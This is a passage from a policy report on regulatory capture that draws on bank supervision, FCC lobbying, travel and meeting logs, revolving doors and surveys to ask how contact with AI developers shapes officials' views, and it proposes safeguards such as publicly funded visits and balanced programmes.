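These results fit together if closeness helps supervisors learn more but also makes them more reluctant to act. Suppose a bank has ten serious problems. A supervisor based nearby finds eight but lets two pass because she doesn't want to upset people she sees every day, so the bank fixes six. A supervisor in a distant city finds four and insists that the bank fix all of them. The nearby supervisor is more deferential, but the public is still better off with her. It would be worse off only if she let more than half of the problems she found pass.

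Kwak would call this weak capture, since the supervision still does some good. Nobody has measured both quantities for the same group of supervisors, so the example shows only that the findings are compatible. The quantitative studies also provide little evidence about resident examination. Gopalan and colleagues compared nearby offices with distant ones, and Kandrac and Schlusche compared ordinary supervision with almost none, but neither study compared a team inside a bank with a team that visits it often.

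The studies of risk-taking would also miss the kind of failure that worried Kwak most. They compare banks that follow the same rules and often answer to the same agency. If everyone at the agency believed that banks could safely calculate their own capital, the error would affect the banks equally and would not appear in the comparison. Local supervisors can be good at noticing that one bank is more reckless than its neighbours and still share the whole industry's mistake. Similarly, an evaluator inside an AI developer might quickly notice that it tests less carefully than its rivals, but she would be less likely to notice a danger that nobody in the industry takes seriously.

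Most AI officials know far less about unreleased models than the New York Fed knew about Goldman, and they have fewer powers. Their position is more like that of the two supervisors with 500 thrifts, so the finance record suggests that they would gain more from closer contact with the labs than they would lose. The risk of deference would grow the longer they stayed.

### Rotation, access and the power to decide

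Banks and supervisors have tried several ways to keep the knowledge and limit the deference. Rotation is the most familiar, but the evidence for it is weak. The New York Fed was already moving its examiners every few years when Beim found them deferential, and no practical rotation could prevent the capture that the supervisor saw within three weeks. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks with a longer relationship with a supervisory office reacted less when it closed. That could mean good habits had lasted, or that the office had grown too lenient for its closure to matter.

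Veltrop and de Haan argue against rotation on the grounds that identification with finance does not depend on how long someone has been a supervisor, though their own figures link longer service to slightly stronger identification. Rotation usually moves a supervisor between banks within the same agency, and their survey did not ask how long people had spent with each bank. A new supervisor may still look at a bank afresh. Kandrac and Schlusche cite research in which banks put off fixing problems until a stricter supervisor arrived, which suggests that changing the supervisor changes what banks do.

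A legal right of access has a clearer benefit, because a supervisor who can demand a document doesn't have to stay on good terms with the people who hold it. The right is useful only if the agency has enough staff and they are willing to use it. The two supervisors left overseeing the thrifts were too few. Segarra needed months and two requests to get Goldman's conflict-of-interest policies for each of its divisions. The equivalent for AI evaluators inside a company would be a right to see test records and internal models without negotiating for each one.

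Taking decisions away from the people on site to guard against friendship can remove the judgement that makes them useful. The thrift system had separate examiners who worked for Washington, checked the books for technical breaches and had no authority to question what a loan was worth. The regional supervisors did make such judgements, and risk rose when they left. If Beim's interviews and the Santander episode are a fair guide, New York Fed managers away from the bank softened findings as often as they strengthened them.

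A better arrangement would let the resident examiner record what she found and let someone else decide what to do about it. Segarra proposed something close to this when she offered to submit her conclusion and let her superiors overrule her, but Silva asked her to change the finding before she submitted it. Under her proposal, the finding would have stayed on file beside her superiors' reasons for rejecting it, and a later reviewer could have judged who was right.

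## Telecoms regulators: paid travel, private meetings and public logs

The public knows how New York Fed examiners talked to Goldman Sachs only because one of them recorded the meetings. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is much more open. A company that meets FCC officials about a proposed rule must file a summary, which anyone can read online. Journalists have also obtained the agency's travel records and counted its officials' trips by who paid for them.

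The FCC regulates communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable. The president appoints its five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and picks one of them to be chairman and control the agenda. The commissioners vote on major rules and staff decide most other matters. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *FCC Should Take Steps to Ensure Equal Access to Rulemaking Information* (2007) that commissioners made 1,835 decisions between 2002 and 2006, and staff made 17,406.

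Companies seek private time with these officials because small changes to a rule can be worth a lot to the companies. An exemption for one class of phone company may matter more to its members than the rest of the rule. When the FCC was about to vote on net neutrality in 2024, lobbyists expected few changes to the draft. Larry Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a think tank, said that late meetings with commissioners in the majority are a way to "work the ref" and get slight adjustments, according to Communications Daily's *No Major Changes Expected in Net Neutrality Order; Lobbying Focuses on Democrats* (2024).

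### Eight years of paid trips

In May 2003 the Center for Public Integrity (2003), a nonprofit investigative newsroom, counted more than 2,500 trips that FCC officials had taken at outsiders' expense since 1995, at a cost of nearly $2.8 million. Telecoms and broadcasting interests paid for most of the trips, universities and international organisations paid for some, and consumer groups paid for none. The largest sponsor, the National Association of Broadcasters, spent $191,472 to bring 206 officials to its events.

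Taxpayers funded about $2 million of FCC travel a year at the time, according to TV Technology's *FCC takes free travel and data from regulated industry*, so outsiders paid for roughly 15 per cent of the total. But a few officials travelled often. Robert Pepper, the FCC's policy chief, took 104 trips worth $149,595, and Roy Stewart, who oversaw broadcasting for most of the period, took 107.

The trips appear to have been legal, and the FCC's lawyers reviewed each one. Pepper said he would rather the agency paid, but that budgets were tight and the alternative was to stay at home. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy said she travelled to see demonstrations that nobody could put on in Washington. Harold Furchtgott-Roth, a former commissioner, valued meeting people who couldn't afford a lobbyist, and said the trips had never affected his vote. He may be right, but the doctors who prescribed more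 of two drugs after a free symposium also denied that the trip had influenced them.

The FCC's ethics office approved almost all travel to big trade shows because it assumed that people with many viewpoints attended. That was partly true. Andrew Schwartzman of the Media Access Project, a consumer group, said that officials whom broadcasters lobbied in April would hear the other side from cable companies in May, but he pointed out that the public had no convention of its own.

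The biggest sponsor, the broadcasters' association, lost on the main issue of the day, whether to relax limits on media ownership. It lobbied to keep the limits, and Fox, CBS and NBC had left it over this. On 2 June 2003 the FCC sided with the networks and raised the share of the national audience that one company's television stations could reach from 35 to 45 per cent.

Viacom, which owned CBS, had paid for only seven trips on its own. At a management conference in 2002, it hosted both the official who designed the ownership proposal and a senior adviser to Michael Powell, the chairman. If paid travel influenced the decision, choosing the right guests mattered more than spending a lot. But Powell had long favoured deregulation and probably needed no persuading.

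### What changed after the report

Representative Frank Wolf, whose subcommittee oversaw the FCC's budget, wrote to Powell in July 2003 asking him to end the practice. The Center for Public Integrity (2003) reported that in August Powell promised to seek about $500,000 more for travel so that the agency could largely stop accepting such trips. The House dropped a ban from a spending bill at the request of Representative Fred Upton, who chaired the telecoms subcommittee, and Congress did not impose one.

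The voluntary change reduced outside-funded travel. FCC staff took 65 such trips in the six months after Powell's letter, according to a follow-up by the Center for Public Integrity (2004), or about two and a half a week, compared with six a week over the previous eight years. The main consumer electronics show paid for five FCC visitors in January 2004, down from 27 a year earlier.

Commissioners almost stopped taking such trips, but their contact with broadcasters continued. The FCC moved $321,000 into their travel budget, which let them attend the broadcasters' next convention at public expense. This removed the gift and any sense of obligation that came with it, but commissioners could still spend several days among broadcasters, with the effects on identity and friendship that Kwak describes.

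Managers below them also kept accepting trips. Stewart took six in those months, paid for by the national broadcasters' association and five state associations. The restriction applied mainly to the FCC's most senior people, but staff made about nine in ten of the agency's decisions.

### Seventy-one meetings and five

The Center for Public Integrity (2003) also used companies' meeting summaries to count private contacts about the ownership rules. Over eight months, FCC officials held 71 meetings with the country's top broadcasters and five with Consumers Union and the Media Access Project, the two main consumer groups working on the issue.

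The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat because it sets ten broadcasters against two consumer groups. Even so, each broadcaster averaged about seven meetings, while each consumer group averaged two or three. The broadcasters could also send more impressive people, including Rupert Murdoch of News Corp. and Mel Karmazin of Viacom, who went from office to office meeting commissioners and their staff.

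The table puts the Center's counts for each commissioner beside their votes on 2 June.

| Commissioner | Party | Meetings with top broadcasters | Outside-funded trips since 1995 | Vote to relax the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Powell, chairman | Republican | 4 | 44 | For |
| Kevin Martin | Republican | 16 | 19 | For |
| Kathleen Abernathy | Republican | 7 | 14 | For |
| Jonathan Adelstein | Democrat | 8 | 3 | Against |
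| Michael Copps | Democrat | 7 | 14 | Against |

All five commissioners voted along party lines, and the number of meetings each had predicts very little about their votes. Powell, who pushed hardest for the change, had the fewest, and Abernathy and Copps had the same number but voted differently. Martin probably had sixteen because he was the swing vote, and companies lobby hardest where they expect to make a difference. One decision by five people is weak evidence, but it illustrates why a count of meetings is a poor measure of influence.

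Counting meetings also gives each one equal weight. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) studied 684 commissioners at eleven US agencies and argue that chairs have taken control from their colleagues, who increasingly leave their posts. If so, one conversation with a chair may matter more than several with anyone else.

### How the meeting log works

The FCC calls a presentation made to its decision-makers while other interested parties are absent "ex parte". The agency's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* divides FCC proceedings into three kinds. Some are exempt from the rules. In restricted proceedings, all parties must have the chance to attend any oral presentation. Most proposed rules come under "permit-but-disclose", which allows private meetings if the visitor files an account of them.

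The current requirements are in *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. After a meeting, the visitor must write a memorandum that lists everyone present and summarises the data and arguments. The summary must do more than list the subjects discussed, and must generally be longer than one or two sentences. A visitor who only repeated earlier written comments can cite the relevant pages instead. The visitor must also file any document shown to staff, but can ask to keep confidential parts out of the public copy.

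The visitor sends the memorandum to the officials who attended and files it, usually electronically, in the proceeding's public record, known as a docket. The deadline is two business days, so a company that meets a commissioner on Tuesday has until midnight on Thursday. The FCC lists new filings, generally at least twice a week, and opponents can then read and answer the argument.

Before a vote, the FCC imposes a quiet period. It must publish the agenda of a public meeting at least a week ahead, and from the day after publication outsiders generally can't lobby on anything listed. Someone who met an official on the day the agenda came out has only until the end of the next business day to file a summary. A few kinds of contact are still allowed during the quiet period, but the visitor must file a summary the same day, and opponents have one business day to reply.

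These rules are stricter than those in force in 2003, when visitors had to disclose only new data or arguments, so a company could repeat its case in person without filing anything. The FCC's *Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) introduced the requirement to document every oral presentation.

### Where the log falls short

The duty to file usually begins when the FCC publishes a proposed rule. Before that, when agenda-setting matters most, companies can discuss what the agency should propose, or whether it should propose anything, without leaving a record. An AI testing body that works through voluntary agreements may never propose a rule, so a log that started at the same point would miss most of its meetings.

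Companies can also pass arguments to a regulator through other parts of government. Michael Marcus, who worked at the FCC for 25 years, describes a case in Marcus Spectrum's *Maybe This ex parte Kerfuffle Will Lead to Real Reform*. During a dispute over a new radio technology, he writes, mobile phone and GPS interests took their objections to the Commerce Department's telecoms agency, which relayed them to FCC managers. Contacts between the two agencies are largely exempt from the rules, so opponents could not quickly find out what the objections were.

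At the FCC, the parties who meet privately with officials write the public summaries of those meetings, though they have the most to hide. A 2014 survey of US agencies found that all but the FCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made their own staff responsible for disclosure. The FCC argues that the issues are complicated and that it is fairer to let the parties summarise their own arguments. This is reasonable and saves staff time, but it only works if someone checks the summaries.

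By Marcus's account, the FCC hardly ever enforced these rules. He found no written finding of a violation before January 2011, more than three decades after the agency adopted them. The agency then listed 14 cases in 2011 and two in each of the next two years. The only payment he found was $10,000 from the state-owned Alaska Railroad, which rarely deals with the FCC. Marcus had long campaigned for stricter enforcement, but his count comes from the agency's own list.

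GAO was more positive about compliance, finding that most filings in four rulemakings it examined followed the rules. But its *FCC Management* (2009) found that summaries could be vague and that meetings could happen just before a vote, which left opponents little chance to respond.

The quiet period also helped insiders. Nine of the 12 groups and companies that GAO interviewed for its 2007 study said FCC staff told them about upcoming votes well before the agenda came out, although the agency's rules prohibited this. The other three learned of a vote only when the agenda appeared, and by then the rules barred them from lobbying. The insiders knew when to make their final case, and the quiet period then stopped anyone else from answering it in person.

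### Who uses the access

Researchers have used the log to study individual lobbying meetings. de Figueiredo and Tiller (2000), in *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying*, collected every contact that parties reported to the FCC in January and February 1998. They counted one contact each time a party approached an official about an issue on a given day. After removing government lobbyists and incomplete entries, they had 823 contacts on 101 issues. A lawyer and a telecoms regulator then rated each issue on questions such as how closely companies' interests aligned.

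On the average issue, large firms made 69 per cent of the contacts, either alone or through a trade association. The study counted a firm as large only if it was in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies. The average issue attracted about eight contacts, but some attracted many times that number and many attracted only a few.

Large firms tended to lobby through a trade association when they agreed with one another, and were more likely to lobby alone when joint lobbying would have revealed business secrets to competitors. Small firms showed no such pattern, perhaps because few of them could afford their own lobbyist.

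Officials have a good reason to hold some private meetings, because a developer is unlikely to describe a weakness in its security or an unannounced model in front of its rivals. If officials met developers only in groups, they would hear less and might hear mainly what the companies agreed on.

A later study, *When Do Firms Hire Lobbyists?* (de Figueiredo and Kim, 2004), used 150 contacts from the log about payments to payphone owners to examine when firms lobby through their own staff and when they hire outsiders. Neither it nor de Figueiredo and Tiller's study tested whether the contacts changed the FCC's decisions. De Figueiredo and Tiller also treated the log as complete because the law required disclosure, but GAO's and Marcus's findings suggest this was too optimistic.

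### Commissioners from the industry

Some commissioners arrive with years of industry contact, and two older studies disagree about whether this affects how they vote. William Gormley found in 1979 that when people moved from broadcasting to the FCC, decisions in the industry's favour became more likely. In 1986 Jeffrey Cohen also looked at what commissioners did after leaving the FCC, and found that an industry background did little to explain their votes.

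*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) also lists Cohen's study among several in which lenient regulators were less likely to move on to industry jobs. One explanation is that toughness shows future employers that a regulator is capable. Because so few commissioners serve at once, one or two unusual careers can change the results of any such study.

Party has a more consistent effect. *Partisan Balance with Bite* quotes an unpublished 2007 study by Daniel Ho, which found that commissioners' party strongly predicted their votes, even among those appointed by presidents of the same party. Careers may have more effect on the topics commissioners discuss than on how they vote. NewsLab summarises an analysis of 7,530 FCC documents, which found that both party and industry careers were related to those topics.

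Moves from regulator to industry attract the most criticism. In January 2011 FCC Commissioner Meredith Baker voted to approve Comcast's merger with NBC Universal, and about four months later she announced that she was leaving to lobby for Comcast, as WHYY's *FCC commissioner leaves to lobby for Comcast* reported. The commission approved the merger by four votes to one, so her vote did not decide it. Her move shows how easily a lawful job change can make an earlier decision look suspect, whatever the reasons for it.

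Evidence of favouritism is stronger for officials who handle individual companies' cases. Emery and Faccio cite research showing that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door* (Katic, 2015) studied the Agriculture Department's approvals of genetically modified seeds. Companies that had employed an official, or later would, got better outcomes while that official was in office, but lost this advantage once the official joined them. That suggests the advantage came from the official's influence rather than from expertise gained by hiring the official.

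An FCC commissioner casts one of five public votes on rules that affect a whole industry, whereas an examiner often judges one firm's application with few people watching. An evaluator stationed inside an AI developer would be in a position more like the examiner's, so the reassuring results about FCC votes may not apply to her. Emery and Faccio also cite a study that found stricter oversight by state insurance commissioners where laws restricted their moves into industry.

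### Have the logs changed anything?

The logs made contact visible. Without them, journalists could not have counted 71 meetings against five, and opponents would not know which arguments to answer. The trade press still uses them. *Top Groups Lobbying The FCC* (Cole, 2026) reported nearly 150 lobbying contacts in March 2026.

There is little sign that disclosure made access more equal. The FCC began requiring it in the late 1970s, yet a quarter of a century later the broadcasters still had far more meetings than the consumer groups. The gap might have been wider without a log, but this is unknown because none of the research on the logs compares each side's share of meetings before and after a rule change, such as the one in 2011.

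There is even less evidence about how contact affects decisions. The Technology Policy Institute's *A Closer Look at Those FCC Emails* sorted messages to the FCC about net neutrality by sender and subject, but conceded that this revealed little about whether the messages had mattered. Logs have the same limitation, because they record what a visitor argued but not what the official already thought.

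Publicity changed travel faster than meetings because Wolf, who had power over the FCC's budget, used the figures to demand a change. His demand was also simple, that the agency stop accepting the money. Balancing meetings is harder because an agency can't make consumer groups ask for time they lack the staff to use. Copps and Adelstein sought other views themselves by holding more than a dozen informal hearings around the country. Adelstein said nobody at the hearings spoke in favour of larger media companies. The hearings did not change the result of the June vote.

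Regulators can also structure written consultations around set questions. An FCC report on its own procedures pointed to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and its Canadian counterpart, whose consultations ask a modest number of grouped and numbered questions. This format lets the regulator choose the questions and makes it easier to compare a company's answer with a critic's. It doesn't reveal what the company said in private, so it could add to a public log of meetings but not replace one.

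## What is known about the beliefs of AI officials

To tell whether access changes officials' beliefs, researchers would need to know what officials thought before and after a meeting. The FCC's logs don't record this, and researchers have almost no such data for AI policy. They do have interviews with people who watch officials at work, collections of news reports, a few surveys and some experiments on related questions.

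### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

Wei and colleagues gathered early evidence on industry's influence on AI policymakers from 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. None of the interviewees worked for a developer at the time, and only two were current or former congressional staff.

Experts in seven interviews were concerned about the influence of status. Some described elected officials who adopted executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". They also said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date and promoted the opinions of "builders", who supposedly knew the technology too well to be afraid of it. Both observations fit Kwak's theory.

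None of the interviewees suggested that officials identified with the AI industry the way bank supervisors had with banks. When lobbyists appealed to a shared identity, it was usually political party or, in European countries with their own AI companies to protect, nationality. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

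The finding about identity is weaker than it looks, because none of the 17 interviewees worked at a regulator or a testing body, where officials deal with developers most often. The researchers also showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers about status. Finally, the interviewees were judging what influenced other people. A think tank researcher may notice that a senator enjoys a chief executive's company, but can't know how the senator would have voted without that relationship.

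The interviews also took place before any government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, and some interviewees expected more people to move between government and industry once there were rules to enforce. California and New York have since passed laws, Anthropic has hired a former adviser to the British prime minister, and former lab researchers hold senior posts at AISI. Officials who identify with developers are therefore more likely to exist now than in early 2024, although nobody has checked.

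Companies' message to officials has changed too. The interviewees mostly described companies warning that regulation would hold back innovation or let China win. By September 2026, ABC News was reporting that the industry was urgently warning about the harm AI could do.

### What 100 news articles can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hyping a technology and ignoring existing laws. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

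Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers shared stories about AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in ten of the forum articles but only two of the Reuters reports. The revolving door appeared in six forum articles and four Reuters reports. People who study capture are likely to share stories about lobbying, so the Reuters set is a better guide to what the press covers.

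Even the Reuters set gives little evidence of how often any of these things happen. Reporters usually learn about a private briefing only if somebody announces or leaks it, and routine calls between aides and developers are not news. The search also kept only articles with certain words in the title, and more than half of those words were the names of companies or of Elon Musk. This favoured stories in which a company was already prominent.

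Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable procedure, but another pair of readers could well have reached a total quite different from 249.

The total is also not a count of captured policies, because it includes lobbying whether or not the public ended up worse off. Wei and colleagues would require both influence and harm for capture. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which their count alone does not justify.

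The study's closest label to officials' beliefs is the one for governments that adopt the industry's framing. It appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness, in eight articles. A minister who talks about competitiveness may have picked up the idea from a company, but ministers worried about it long before there were AI developers. The study has no label for status, friendship or shared identity, so it could not have found those kinds of cultural capture even if they were common.

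### Surveys and experiments

Few surveys have asked officials what they believe about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

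Presumably very few of these officials had toured a developer's offices or had a private briefing, yet their opinions changed a great deal within a year. The most likely cause is ChatGPT and the publicity around it, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. An official who changes her mind in the months after a lab visit might therefore have done so anyway, and in a study that followed only visitors, the effect of the news would look like an effect of the visit.

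Democrats and Republicans in the survey expected broadly similar risks and benefits from AI, but Democrats were more likely to support policies to deal with them. A demonstration might likewise convince officials of both parties that a model is powerful without reducing their disagreement about what to do. Of the officials surveyed, 52 per cent did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. These officials would gain the most from a good briefing but are the least able to judge whether a briefing is good.

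Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states, but its subject was how AI policy becomes partisan. Neither survey covered members of Congress, their aides or federal regulators, who have much more contact with frontier developers.

Nobody appears to have published a study that questioned AI officials before and after a lab visit or a briefing. In the nearest experiment on AI, reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some just described the organisation. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a summary of the research, stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did, and arguments about ethical harm engaged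 both parties as much as arguments about competitiveness. The experiment measured attention rather than belief, but it suggests that a vivid demonstration could hold an official's interest as well as a table of test results, even when the table is better evidence.

The closest precedent for a controlled study of AI briefings is Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), which randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals unrelated to AI. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he did this for a caucus in a southern legislature. He met about 75 legislators and had briefings ready on 16 bills. A legislature could use the same method to study AI briefings, but the results might differ when the briefer works for a company with a product to sell. In later experiments by Zelizer, Camp and Schwam-Baird, lobbyists' briefings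 and emails had no effect.

### Too calm or too alarmed

People who think AI developers influence officials disagree about the direction of that influence. A lab visit could leave an official too relaxed about a danger or too frightened of it. The official could also judge the danger correctly but defer too much to the company about how to address it.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most American voters said that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none.

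But by 2026 it was doubtful that access to developers explained why officials were calm about AI's risks. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that President Trump had no interest in worrying about dystopian risks. Several of the people then raising those risks ran AI companies, so if Trump was too calm, it was not because he believed everything developers told him. He may have listened more to the developers who played the risks down, or he may already have made up his mind.

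Others think officials are too alarmed, and that the alarm serves the largest companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases its argument on the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they brought in customers. The institute compares sincere AI safety campaigners to the Baptists, and large developers that can afford to comply with rules their smaller rivals can't to the bootleggers. It adds that campaigners can change how lawmakers understand an issue by meeting them repeatedly, which would make dinner with a safety nonprofit a channel of influence, just as a tour of a developer is.

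The theory depends on large developers wanting costly rules, and the evidence for that is mixed. Experts in only three of the 17 interviews in 2024 talked about companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One of these experts thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. But some developers support binding rules, and an official can't easily tell whether they do so out of concern or self-interest.

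Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, make a similar complaint from the left. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and they think this set off a "mass panic" that suited the developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed letting the biggest companies coordinate a slowdown, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appeared to be setting up a body to regulate themselves. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the talk of a slowdown has more to do with the companies' heavy spending than with safety, and they would rather use existing laws.

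The two critics of alarm disagree about remedies. The R Street Institute wants to rely heavily on private governance, including self-regulation, while Wimbish and Dayen regard self-regulation by the biggest developers as a cartel. An official who decided to be less alarmed would still have to choose between these views.

Neither critic shows that private access caused the alarm, and the best-documented case suggests another cause. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. If those sources were right, a publicly reported resignation influenced these senators more than any private meeting did.

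Developers also give officials conflicting advice. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter among developers of a bipartisan bill that the Senate Commerce Committee was negotiating in September. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. An official who hears from both companies is less likely to defer to either on that question. Hearing from both does not protect her judgement on matters where all the developers agree, such as the view that private companies should be the ones to build these systems.

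### When contact annoys officials

Closer contact can also make officials trust developers less. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found in October that members of both parties had grown tired of AI executives. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said that no group seemed "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that billionaires could not be trusted to decide how to keep people safe. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

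One of the complaints does concern private access. Amodei joined President Trump and other AI leaders at the White House in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. It may have had good reason to finish those reviews first, but the officials had just spent an afternoon with its chief executive and felt misled by his silence. The delay would probably have annoyed them less if he had not attended.

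Most of the other complaints are about what executives say publicly in interviews and weekend blog posts. A reporter selected them, and some come from unnamed sources, so they don't establish how common the irritation is. Moreno met Sam Altman in July, and in October he attacked Amodei's company, a competitor of Altman's. The attack could reflect what Altman told him, or just a dislike of Amodei's warnings.

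Annoyance does not make officials' beliefs more accurate either. If Amodei is right about the dangers, a senator who dismisses them because he finds Amodei tiresome makes as serious a mistake as one who believes everything a charming executive tells him.

### A study of the travel filings

Watching one official over time can't separate the effect of access from other influences. In mid-September Trump was uninterested in the risks. He had lunch with the AI leaders on 29 September, and by 24 October his administration had a Super Intelligence Force working on how companies should report incidents. The lunch may have contributed, but so may the polls, the approaching election or the incidents.

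Congressional travel offers a better test, and a researcher could run it without anyone's permission. House filings name each traveller and give the dates of each trip, and sponsors must list everyone they invited. The researcher could compare offices that sent an aide on an AI trip with offices that were invited by the same sponsor but sent nobody, following both groups from a year before the trip to a year after. The two groups should be more alike than travelling offices and the rest of the House, because the sponsor chose both.

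For each office she would record the AI bills it co-sponsored, the letters it signed and the positions it took in press releases, and mark each one as for or against what the hosts wanted. Suppose that 30 per cent of offices in both groups sided with the hosts beforehand. Afterwards the figure is 45 per cent among offices that travelled and 40 per cent among those that did not. The estimated effect of the trip is the difference between the two changes:

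(45 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 5 percentage points

The ten-point rise among offices that stayed at home stands for the news and everything else that affected both groups.

The people marking positions should not know which offices travelled, and they would need clearer rules than those that left Birhane's readers with nothing in common on 35 articles. Counting how often a member repeats a company's phrases would be a poor measure, because officials often mention an argument without accepting it. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Co-sponsoring a bill is a firmer commitment than mentioning an argument.

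Small samples are a serious weakness. Software.org invited nearly 90 House aides to San Francisco and eight went. If about 30 per cent of offices side with the hosts, a comparison of eight offices with 80 could produce a gap of 33 points by chance. Pooling many trips, to reach perhaps 100 offices that travelled and 300 that did not, would reduce this to about 10 points. The pooled study would have a four in five chance of detecting an effect of about 15 points. The two estimates for dinners with California legislators were 12 points and more than 25, so even the pooled study might miss an important effect.

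The most damaging weakness is that aides choose whether to go. An office that is about to write an AI bill has a good reason to send someone, and it will be active on AI whether or not the aide learned anything on the trip. The researcher could check whether the two groups were already diverging before the trip, but this would miss an office that became interested in the same month. She could also look separately at aides who accepted and then had to cancel, like the two who dropped out of the Austin trip. Cancellations are closer to chance, but they are rare.

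Offices that stayed at home can be influenced too, because their aides may go on another sponsor's trip, meet developers in Washington or learn from colleagues who travelled. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Zelizer describes legislators as taking cues from their best-informed colleagues. If aides do the same, the trip would change both groups and the study would underestimate its effect. Party could also distort the results. Tran and colleagues cite research by Furnas and others showing that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers cited by partisan committees and think tanks were cited by both sides. The researcher should therefore compare offices within the same party, which makes each group smaller still.

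Finally, the filings record who travelled and bills record what members of Congress did, but neither records what the aide believed. A change in the hosts' favour could mean that she learned something true. Comparing trips with different hosts would help show whether she had. If aides came back from both Stanford's course and the trade bodies' tours more concerned about what models can do, they would most likely have learned about the models. If only the offices whose aides went on the trade bodies' tours became keener on blocking state AI laws, the hosts' interests would be a better explanation, unless those offices were already moving that way when they accepted the invitation.

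## Safeguards on contact: who pays, who attends and what is recorded

Governments can change the terms on which officials meet developers without waiting for a study of congressional travel. They can pay for visits, put critics on the programme, publish a record of contact, move staff between posts and limit the jobs they take. Researchers have tested few of these rules directly, so the case for them rests partly on how influence works and partly on what happened in other industries.

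### Paying for visits with public money

Public funding removes the sense of obligation that a sponsor's gift can create. Disclosing the gift did not weaken that obligation in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment. The FCC sharply cut its outside-funded trips within months, so an agency can make the switch.

Replacing every privately sponsored trip would cost Congress a modest sum, roughly $5 million a year at the rate sponsors were spending in early 2026. Replacing only the AI trips would cost far less. Sending 100 aides on a trip as expensive as the one to Austin would cost about $177,000.

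When public money pays for an official's travel, the official owes the company nothing for the journey but still has the same social contact with it. In October 2024, for example, taxpayers paid more than £6,000 for a British official to travel to a dinner and "strategic dialogue" with Google, according to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025).

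Companies can also take hospitality to the officials. Kwak notes that AT&T sent the FCC 1,530 cupcakes in December 2010, while the agency was setting rules for internet traffic. One expert told Wei and colleagues about dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". A ministry that pays for its officials' travel also has to choose the programme, because if the developer writes the timetable, they will see much the same things a sponsor would have shown them.

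### Who else is in the room

A balanced itinerary mainly limits agenda-setting, but it may also keep an aide from seeing herself as one of the technical people. The House Ethics Committee could require sponsors to give, say, a third of programme hours to people with no financial stake in the industry. The Innovative Future Collective's trip would have met this requirement, but Software.org's trip to San Francisco would not.

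Nobody has tested whether aides come back from balanced trips with different views. Sponsors could also satisfy the rule with friendly outsiders, such as a think tank that technology companies fund, unless the rule required speakers to declare their funding. The burden falls mostly on the critics, who have fewer staff to spare for a day with visiting aides.

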